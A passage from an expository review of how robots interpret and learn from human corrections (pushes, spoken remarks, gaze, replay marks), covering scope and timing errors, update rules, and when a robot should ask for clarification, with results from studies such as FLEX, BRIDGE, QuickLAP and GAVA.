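The system can also find the right segment but change the wrong weight. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a person pushes a robot's arm closer to the table and accidentally tilts the coffee. The rule above updates the weights for both height and tilt. The paper's alternative assumes that each correction is about one feature, and updates only the weight for the feature that changed most.

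In the mug run, slowing the pass also makes the run one second longer. If duration is a feature, the ordinary rule raises its weight by 1, so the robot learns that the person likes long runs. The one-feature rule could be worse because, in raw units, duration changes by 1 and speed by only 0.20, so it would pick duration and ignore speed. An engineer can prevent this by scaling the features sensibly.

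Language has an advantage here because "too fast" names the feature. In *QuickLAP*, an LLM writes a mask that can let the correction change speed but not duration. But if the mask leaves out the feature the person meant, the correction can't affect that feature.

### How a wrong object reverses a preference

When a person says "the milk, not the butter", the weight on milk should go up by α and the weight on butter should go down by α. If the system swaps the two objects, each weight moves by α in the wrong direction. The robot then needs one correct interpretation to return to its original weights.

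"Not that one" lowers only one weight, but it can still leave the robot with the opposite preference to the person's. Suppose the weights on the red and blue mugs start equal, and the person rejects the red mug because they prefer the blue. If the system ties "that one" to the blue mug, the blue weight drops below the red, and the robot will choose red next time. This applies when the reward is a sum of separate weights. A robot that keeps a probability for each reading, as in the earlier three-mug example, would shift its beliefs less.

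### What too wide or too narrow a scope costs

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* measures some of the loss in performance from getting a correction's scope wrong. Its system, FLEX, uses GPT-4o to add, widen or remove features in a robot's reward. The paper compares FLEX with ALGAE, which can only add features. The scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

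| What the feature list needed | ALGAE | FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| A new feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A wider feature | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| One feature removed | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A new feature and one removed | 0.59 | 1.00 |

In these small navigation tasks, a feature that was too narrow did much more harm than a single unnecessary one. But in sequences of five corrections with a simulated arm, the methods that FLEX was compared with got worse as they received more corrections, partly because they accumulated features unrelated to what the person wanted. Some of these methods produced such erratic arm movements that the researchers had participants watch a simulation instead of the real robot.

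FLEX uses the LLM's general knowledge to determine how far to widen a feature. This works for common preferences, but the feature would be too broad for someone who cares about one laptop and no other electronics. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly a person feels, so "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't increase the weight on distance.

### What late feedback does to learning

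*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested late feedback more directly, using a simulated observer who approved of each move towards the exit of a maze and disapproved of the others. The feedback came at once 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. One learner credited all feedback to the current step, so it assigned 70% of the signals to the wrong step. This learner was faster than a program that received no feedback when there were no delays, but did only about as well as that program when there were.

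Arakawa and colleagues' own method spread each signal over several recent steps, assuming that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. That assumption was wrong, but the method still benefited from the signals, so a rough idea of the delay was enough in this maze.

Zhu and colleagues varied the delay before a takeover. A program that already controlled a simulated humanoid well took over from a learner when the learner's errors had built up. The researchers then trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with low, average or high delay.

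| Average delay in the data | Reward | Runs cut short (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

HG-DAgger discards the learner's own steps, so the delay didn't mislabel anything. The late data were worse because they showed how to recover from serious trouble rather than how to avoid it.

Wrong labels can add to this. Zhu and colleagues also tested a method that treats the steps before a takeover as bad and learns a cost from them. Marking every step in a 30-step window as bad worked poorly, as did marking every step outside a 5-step window as good. They settled on marking only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. With this version, cars crashed or left the road in every run of a simulated motorway task, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. But on a roundabout they did so less often than HG-DAgger's cars, so the damage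 depends on the task.

The researchers' method compares stretches of motion using the supervisor's rating of how late each takeover was. When they replaced these ratings with the lateness they had asked for in advance, the share of motorway runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. That was still lower than with the other methods, so even inaccurate information about the delay was useful.

Errors at the end of a segment matter too. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), people who decided by hand when to return control to the robot sometimes kept recording after the recovery was over, in situations the policy already handled well. Automatic switching gave higher average success over seven tasks. A system that ties a spoken correction to the right fault but ends the segment too late would similarly add unnecessary changes.

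### When more corrections help, and when they make things worse

Some errors matter less as corrections accumulate. If a system swaps two objects at random with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. With p = 0.15 the robot learns at 70% of full speed, with p = 0.5 it learns nothing, and above that it learns the opposite of what people want. Arakawa and colleagues trained a small robot car to get through a maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback, even though the software confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time. They don't report a comparison with error-free feedback, so it is unknown how much the mistakes affected learning.

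Corrections assigned to the wrong segment don't cancel in this way. Suppose the run has five phases, and a system assigns 60% of corrections to the right phase and 10% to each of the others. After 100 equal corrections, the weight for the right phase has moved by 60 units and each of the others by 10. The robot can identify the worst phase, but it also does the other four too slowly. Other evidence has to move those weights back, such as praise or the many runs in which nobody objected to slow carrying.

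Systematic errors get worse with repetition. A system that always attributes a correction to the latest motion would assign all 100 units to the wrong phase. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* found that people's decision to step in depended on the path leading up to it, so they don't seem to judge only the latest state.

Treating a correction as a judgment of the entire path isn't a good solution. In the follow-up study by Wang and Fitzgerald, a network that learned from neighbouring steps inferred the goal better than one that learned to rank every earlier step against every later one. Ranking all pairs raised the error from 0.159 to 0.216 when approval was assumed to fall steadily, a difference within the margin of error, and from 0.239 to 0.500 when it was assumed to peak first. The researchers suggest that the timing of a correction is better evidence of local changes than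 of the whole run before it.

A fixed two-second window can produce either type of error. If the tray always stands just past the glass, every "too fast there" also slows the robot's approach to the tray. If the layout changes from run to run, each window includes different harmless motions, and only the pass beside the glass appears in every window.

Averaging also works best when the corrections are independent, and often they aren't. A person who says "slower" and then sees the robot creep towards the tray may say "faster" next, in reaction to the first misreading. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) compared robots that interpreted each push separately with robots that considered the whole sequence, and found that people conveyed what they wanted best when the robot considered the sequence. MacGlashan and colleagues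 found that people also judge a motion against what the robot did before, so a system that treats each remark as a fixed rating of the motion may keep misreading someone as the robot improves.

Sometimes a distorted signal does no lasting harm. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proved a condition for this. Suppose a robot learns from substitute feedback, and every policy that is best according to that feedback is also best for the real task. Then

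0 ≤ V\* − V ≤ Wδ,

where V\* is the best achievable value on the real task, V is the value of the learned policy, W is the largest size that the value can have, and δ measures how far the learned policy is from a best one. As δ shrinks, so does the loss. If the person doesn't mind how slowly the mug approaches the tray, misplaced blame there could meet this condition. If they're waiting for their coffee, it doesn't, because the best policy under the distorted feedback is too slow.

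### Why the person may not notice

An LLM that misreads a correction usually still returns a sensible instruction, such as "Slow down near the tray" when the person meant the glass. Nothing in the wording shows the mistake. OLAF's training data contain only the chosen movement, so an engineer can't later check it against the person's words.

The person sees only the next run. After the relabelling described above, with a single run as training data, the mug passes the glass at 0.24 metres per second instead of 0.40, so the correction appears to have worked. The approach to the tray also takes 0.9 seconds longer than before, but the person may not notice this or may put it down to caution. A scope error can therefore stay hidden until someone moves the glass.

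People can notice when a correction has side effects. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study in which participants answered questions about two learning methods. Their answers differed significantly between the methods only on questions about unintended changes, such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. But the researchers had shown them both the faulty path and the ideal one beforehand, and people at home don't get to see an ideal path.

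### Learning less from corrections that fit badly

Most learning methods assume that the person cares about a feature on the robot's list. If the only feature on the list is height above the table and someone turns the robot's hand to keep a cup upright, the robot will interpret any accidental change in height as a preference about height. Bobu and colleagues' study tested a way to limit this error.

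Their method first measures how efficient the push was. It compares the actual push u with the smallest push u\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose someone pushes with a force of 5 units. If 4.9 of those point towards the table, the difference in brackets is about 1. If only 3 do, it is 16, and β is about 16 times lower. A low β suggests that the person wasn't trying to change the height.

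The method then converts β into a probability p that the known features explain the correction, using pushes from people whose aims the researchers knew. Written for rewards instead of costs, the update becomes

**w** ← **w** + αp(Φ(corrected) − Φ(original)).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with p = 0 the robot learns nothing from the push.

Twelve people corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's list of features lacked the relevant one, its final path was significantly closer to the ideal if it discounted the corrections than if it didn't (p-value 0.001). When the list included the feature, discounting made no detectable difference (p-value 0.9991), so it seems to have done little harm. The robot can't learn the missing feature by discounting corrections.

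In reinforcement learning, a reward at one step normally raises the value of the steps that lead to it, so rewarding the wrong step can also raise the value of the steps before it. *Q-OIL* (2026) limits this spread. It gives the robot a bonus for what people do when they intervene, but stops that bonus from spreading to states where nobody intervened. In tests with human participants, it learned faster and coped with imperfect corrections.

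Bobu and colleagues' method fails when the wrong feature happens to fit the demonstrations. They asked twelve people to show a robot arm how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their body. The robot had no feature for the person's body, but had one for distance from a laptop. From one starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and adding them lowered that confidence.

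The researchers expect this problem to grow as robots can represent more features. That is a concern for LLMs, which can name almost any feature and will nearly always find one that fits. A similar check for speech could still catch some errors. In the mug run, it could reject the reading that the robot placed the mug too fast, because placing was slower than any part of the carry. It would have more trouble choosing between the fast pass and the sudden braking that ended it, since both fit the words and the recording.

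## When should the robot ask, and what other signals can settle what was meant?

The robot doesn't need to resolve an ambiguity when the same change would fix either problem. "Too fast there" could refer to the mug's fast pass by the glass or to the sudden braking, but both disappear if the mug passes the glass at 0.15 metres per second in the next run, like the rest of the carry. The robot does need to know whether the person meant the glass or the tray. If it can't tell, it can guess, ask or use another signal.

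### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of acting on the likeliest reading is higher than the cost of interrupting. Suppose the robot gives the glass a probability of 0.7 and the tray 0.3. A wrong guess costs the person 20 seconds, for another 12-second run and a repeated complaint, and a question costs them 4 seconds. The expected cost of acting on the glass is

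0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds.

That is more than 4, so the robot should ask. With these numbers, it should act without asking only if the most likely reading has a probability of at least 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. If a wrong guess also goes into the training data and takes 200 seconds to undo, the threshold rises to 0.98.

This assumes that the answer settles the matter. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, allow for answers that don't. They write γ for the probability that a reply resolves the question and η for the probability that such a reply is correct. If a question costs c, a wrong guess costs C and acting without asking has an expected cost of R, then asking costs

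c + (1 − γ)R + γ(1 − η)C.

With γ = 0.7 and η = 0.9, one of the tested combinations, the total for asking in the mug example is 4 + 1.8 + 1.4 = 7.2 seconds. That is more than 6, so the robot should go with its best guess.

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) uses a similar rule for a robot that fetches things people point at. The robot can ask one yes/no question about a feature, such as colour or position, that divides the candidates. In one trial with several bottles, the two most likely had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot keeps the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. Here it keeps only these two and rescales their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. A question that separates them is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 43% of the value of success.

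The share of trials with a successful plan rose from 83.3% to 91.7% when the robot asked questions. Across 24 trials, that is a gain of only two, which could easily be chance.

The probabilities are a weak point of any such rule. Lu and colleagues take theirs partly from a VLM's confidence scores, which they didn't calibrate because that would require a huge set of examples. In the mug run, if the model gave a confidence of 0.9 but was right only 70% of the time, the robot would expect to lose an average of 2 seconds by acting without asking, and would skip a question it should have asked.

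### BRIDGE: announce the change or ask

BRIDGE, the system that Wang and colleagues built for robots that give older people physical help, responds to remarks about its motion in one of two ways. It either says what it will change or asks what the person meant. (*Masked IRL*, by contrast, fills in missing words without telling the person.)

The LLM, GPT-4.1, receives the planned trajectory as a numbered list of waypoints. Each entry gives only the nearest body landmark, such as "left wrist", or "none" if the arm isn't near one. The list leaves out positions, speeds and forces. The LLM also receives the remark and the last exchange, so it can interpret "a little bit more" or "undo that".

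It replies with multipliers for speed, force or attraction towards a landmark. These can apply to the whole trajectory, to chosen waypoints or to the area around a landmark, where the effect fades with distance d:

speed factor = 1 + (k − 1) exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = 7 cm.

Wang and colleagues give this formula for increases and treat decreases similarly. With k = 0.5, the arm moves at half speed at the landmark, about 70% at 7 cm from it and 93% at 14 cm. If the glass were a landmark, this would slow the mug gradually near it.

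But the prompt has no field for when the person spoke or where the arm was at that moment. It also includes an instruction to change the whole trajectory unless the remark clearly refers to a part of it. "There" refers to a part, but the LLM would have little evidence about which one.

After an unclear remark such as "This doesn't feel good", the robot changes nothing and asks an open question. The LLM is prompted not to suggest options, so that people stay in control of what they ask for. An open question can bring up a meaning that the system hadn't considered, but the LLM then has to interpret the answer too. Lu and colleagues avoid that second interpretation by asking yes/no questions, which help only if the right object is among the candidates.

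### What talking back improved

Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried BRIDGE on three tasks with a real robot. They had to move a scratching tool from near the wrist to the upper forearm, adjust how fast the robot fed them apple sauce, and adjust the pressure of a washcloth. Each person did every task once with BRIDGE, once with a version that made changes without speaking, and once with a version that listened and paused but never changed its motion.

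People rated BRIDGE higher than the unresponsive version on all six survey questions. Compared with the silent version, they found BRIDGE more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and could tell more easily what had changed. Their ratings of task success and their own control didn't differ significantly between BRIDGE and the silent version. Talking back seems to have improved people's understanding of the robot more than the outcome of the tasks.

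BRIDGE also responded fairly quickly. The arm paused when a person finished speaking and started along its new path an average of 1.7 s later. The LLM took 1.3 s of that time.

The study doesn't show how many misreadings the announcements exposed. Each task also had one main quality to adjust, so the LLM had less to work out than it would with "too fast there".

### Why it helps to say the reading aloud

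If the robot wrongly takes "too fast there" to mean near the tray and changes its motion without saying so, the person can't discover the error until the next run. If the robot first says "I'll slow down near the tray", they can answer "no, by the glass" before the arm moves. The person knows what they meant, so they can check the robot's interpretation in a second or two.

People can't always detect an error from the motion alone. In the washing task, participants rated even the version that ignored them highly for success, and its ratings didn't differ significantly from BRIDGE's. Some said they had felt changes in force that never happened.

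An announcement has to mention whatever the robot might have got wrong. "I'm slowing down" would be true for both the glass and the tray, and "I'll slow down by the glass" leaves out whether the change also applies tomorrow. BRIDGE prompts the language model for one short sentence about the most significant change, so its announcements may omit some of these details.

The sentence must also match the edit. BRIDGE's LLM writes both in the same reply, and it could announce one change and make another. An engineer could reduce this risk by having ordinary code build the sentence from the edit. The person also needs time to object, but BRIDGE restarts the arm without waiting for approval.

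### Do questions tire people?

All the participants in the BRIDGE study saw value in the robot's questions, and one said they wanted to know if it didn't understand. They disagreed more about its announcements. Some liked knowing what was coming, one said the robot didn't need to repeat its plans, and another found the announcements reassuring at first but thought they could become "annoying" over time.

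Frequency may explain part of the difference. BRIDGE asked a question after 17% of remarks, but it announced every change, including ones that nobody could have misunderstood.

This is weak evidence about fatigue, because each person took part in only one session. They also had good reason to welcome questions, since the robot was touching their skin or bringing a spoon to their mouth. Someone correcting a kitchen robot for the tenth time that morning may welcome questions less.

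The ask-or-act rule can account for the person's fatigue if the penalty for a question rises with the number already asked. If the penalty rises from 4 to 8 seconds in the mug example, the confidence needed to act falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so a robot that is 70% sure should act. It could then announce its choice, and the person would need to answer only if the choice is wrong.

### Signals that settle one unknown

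A second signal can sometimes make a question unnecessary. Different signals settle different parts of a correction, and each requires something from the person.

| Signal | What it can settle | What it leaves open | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push on the arm or steering wheel | The moment, if the fault is still happening | Which aspect was wrong | Be at the controls or within reach, and act at once |
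| Pointing or gaze | The object | Whether they want it or reject it | Keep a hand in view or wear eye-tracking glasses |
| Marks on a replay | The segment | Which aspect was wrong | Watch the recording and mark it |
| Adding and removing corrections | How long each one lasts in this run | Whether it applies to later runs | Press a button when it has done its job |

#### A push with words

*QuickLAP*, the system by Abi Nader and colleagues, combines a push with a spoken explanation. The push happens at a known time, and the words show which of its effects the driver wanted, such as more distance from a traffic cone and not a change of lane. For each feature, the new weight is

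θₙₑw = θ + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

μ is the LLM's estimate of the shift, σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate, and ΔΦ is the change caused by the push. A larger Λ keeps a feature's weight closer to its old value. Λ is about 1 for features that the remark concerns and about a million for the others, whose weights usually barely move. When Λ is 1, the words supply 99% of the update if σ² is 0.01, and the push supplies 99% if σ² is 100.

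In simulated driving, Abi Nader and colleagues found an average error of about 0.51 between the learned and true weights with pushes alone. Adding a vague remark, "Be careful", reduced the error to 0.28, and adding "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17. An update based only on the LLM's estimate did about as well in simulation, although the LLM still received information about what the push had changed.

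Fifteen real drivers, all non-experts, gave less clear-cut corrections, such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't match any single feature on the system's list. For these drivers, the combined update had a significantly lower error than either the push or the LLM's estimate alone. They also preferred the combined update overall and found it more understandable than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use.

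One driver said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake. The steering alone would usually have taught the robot the wrong lesson, but the update that combined it with the words avoided this. The researchers didn't measure how reliably the method handles such contradictions. Recording and interpreting a remark took about 3 to 6 seconds in total, although the researchers expect faster models could reduce this to under a second.

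A late push would mislead the system, though. In the mug run, for example, grabbing the arm at 8.2 s would slow the mug near the tray.

#### Pointing and gaze

Lu and colleagues' system estimates how likely it is that someone is pointing at each object from the positions of their eye and fingertip, allowing for error in both. It then multiplies that likelihood by the vision-language model's score for how well the object fits the words. In 100 real scenes, the combination found the right target 83% of the time. Pointing alone found it 51% of the time, and the words and image without pointing found it 46% of the time.

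Pointing is least useful when the candidates are close together, such as three mugs side by side. *GIVE* (2026) notes that if the hand is far from the table, pointing at one object can look almost the same as pointing at its neighbour.

Gaze can help with such requests. In a test in *HEIR* (2026), a person asked a robot to "bring me that thing" with a glasses case and a bottle of water on the table. Without gaze data the robot took the wrong one, and with gaze data it identified the right one. For another request, the system without gaze data concluded that a doll was on the sofa in four of six trials and in a cabinet in the other two. With gaze data, it consistently and correctly chose the sofa. These cases are too few to measure how much gaze helps.

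People don't always look straight at what they mean. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) describes how gaze alone can then fail and how words help by ruling out other objects. In *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026), smart glasses describe aloud the object that the wearer's gaze has selected, and the wearer can correct a mistake by voice.

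In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a person wearing eye-tracking glasses can also change a humanoid robot's target while the robot is moving. This would suit a correction like "not that one", but the speaker might look at either the mug in the gripper, which they reject, or the mug they want. Gaze identifies a mug in both cases, but the robot still has to work out whether to avoid it or fetch it.

#### Marks on a replay

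A replay lets the person show when the fault happened, so the system doesn't have to estimate their reaction time. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum had a robot propose the trajectories expected to be most informative, and an expert divided each one into good and bad segments. The robot used these labels to update the probabilities of possible reward functions.

In simulated grid worlds, the method needed an average of two marks to label all eight steps of a trajectory. For the same labelling effort, the robot learned a better policy than one that asked for the right action in individual uncertain situations. But the "expert" placing the marks was a program that knew the right answer. Cui and Niekum planned a study with people, who might find it harder to say exactly where a fault began.

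In the mug run, marks at 6.0 and 7.0 s would give the target segment directly, and the words "too fast" would give the aspect. But watching the whole run takes 12 seconds, three times as long as the question in the earlier example. The robot could instead show only the four seconds before the person started speaking, which would include the whole fast pass.

Chisari and colleagues point out that marking a recording requires a display, whereas their method needs only a button press at the right time. But live button presses are prone to timing errors that marking a replay avoids.

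#### A stack of corrections

LILAC, an earlier system by Cui and colleagues, lets the person decide how long a correction lasts. The person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and their words change what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", for example, pushing the joystick to one side tilts the gripper. Each new correction goes on top of a stack of remarks, and only the top one affects the controls. When the correction is no longer needed, the person presses a button to remove it, and the remark below takes effect again.

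In the mug run, a person could add "slower" as the mug neared the glass and remove that instruction afterwards. This would show the robot where the correction ended, but not whether to slow down near the glass next time.

Twelve people tried LILAC on tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a book on a shelf. They completed more tasks with it than with a version that didn't accept corrections or a robot that worked alone, and they preferred LILAC on six of seven survey measures. The researchers didn't test the stack separately, so these results show only the value of corrections in general.

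Some participants stayed in correction mode for most of the task and moved the arm along one axis at a time, which is slow. LILAC also processed each remark on its own, so it couldn't resolve "undo that". BRIDGE's record of the last exchange solves that problem without a button.

### When nothing fits the words

All these signals help find something the person really saw, but people can be mistaken. Someone might say "you touched the glass" when the mug passed 5 cm away from it, or "not the cracked one" when none of the mugs is cracked. A system that must always return a segment or an object will return one anyway. It might choose the mug's closest approach to the glass, and the robot would learn from a collision that never happened.

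Sometimes a speaker refers to a real object but uses the wrong word. A driver in the *QuickLAP* study said "coin" instead of "cone", and the LLM worked out the intended meaning because the scene contained a cone and no coin. If no nearby object or event makes sense of the remark, the system must be able to conclude that nothing fits.

Cheng and colleagues' method, GAVA, treats a correction as a hypothesis until the robot's observations support or contradict it. The robot can accept the correction, reject it, inspect the world or ask the person. If π is the probability that the correction is true, accepting it has an expected penalty of (1 − π) times the penalty for believing something false. Rejecting it has an expected penalty of π times the penalty for ignoring something true. The robot compares these with the penalties for inspecting and asking, and chooses the option with the lowest penalty.

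In one example, a simulated person says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The robot has no evidence, so π is 0.5, and accepting or rejecting the claim has an expected cost of 0.5. Asking costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10, so the robot goes to look. It finds the cabinet closed, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim, so it opens the cabinet. The robot finds only a glass bottle and a plate inside and rejects the claim.

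The robot can be sure what an open cabinet contains because the simulator lists everything in it. Inspecting every claim therefore gives perfect accuracy, so the useful test is how much checking GAVA can avoid. Cheng and colleagues gave GAVA statistics on where household objects usually are. In 340 simulated scenarios, GAVA saved the equivalent of about half an action per scenario compared with always inspecting, and made four errors. A second set of 308 scenarios gave similar results. But GAVA wasn't clearly better than a version that had the same statistics and could ask but not inspect, so it's unclear whether inspecting adds much to asking.

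When a person makes a claim about a past run, the robot can check its own recording without taking any of the person's time. It should reject "you touched the glass" only if its sensors would have registered a light touch. If the robot has no contact sensor, an empty contact log is not evidence that it didn't touch the glass.

Most corrections also express a preference, which a recording can't disprove. The log can show that the mug passed the glass at 0.40 metres per second, but not whether that speed was acceptable. Someone who wrongly thought the mug touched the glass can still have a fair complaint, because they probably want more space between the two. The robot could acknowledge this by saying, "I didn't record any contact with the glass. Was I too close?" instead of rejecting the remark.

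Nobody seems to have tested this with spoken corrections. Cheng and colleagues used a text simulation without human participants, and each correction was a single clear claim about where an object was. A remark such as "too fast there" could be both ambiguous and mistaken. If the robot found no match in its recording, it would also have to consider whether it had misunderstood the words.
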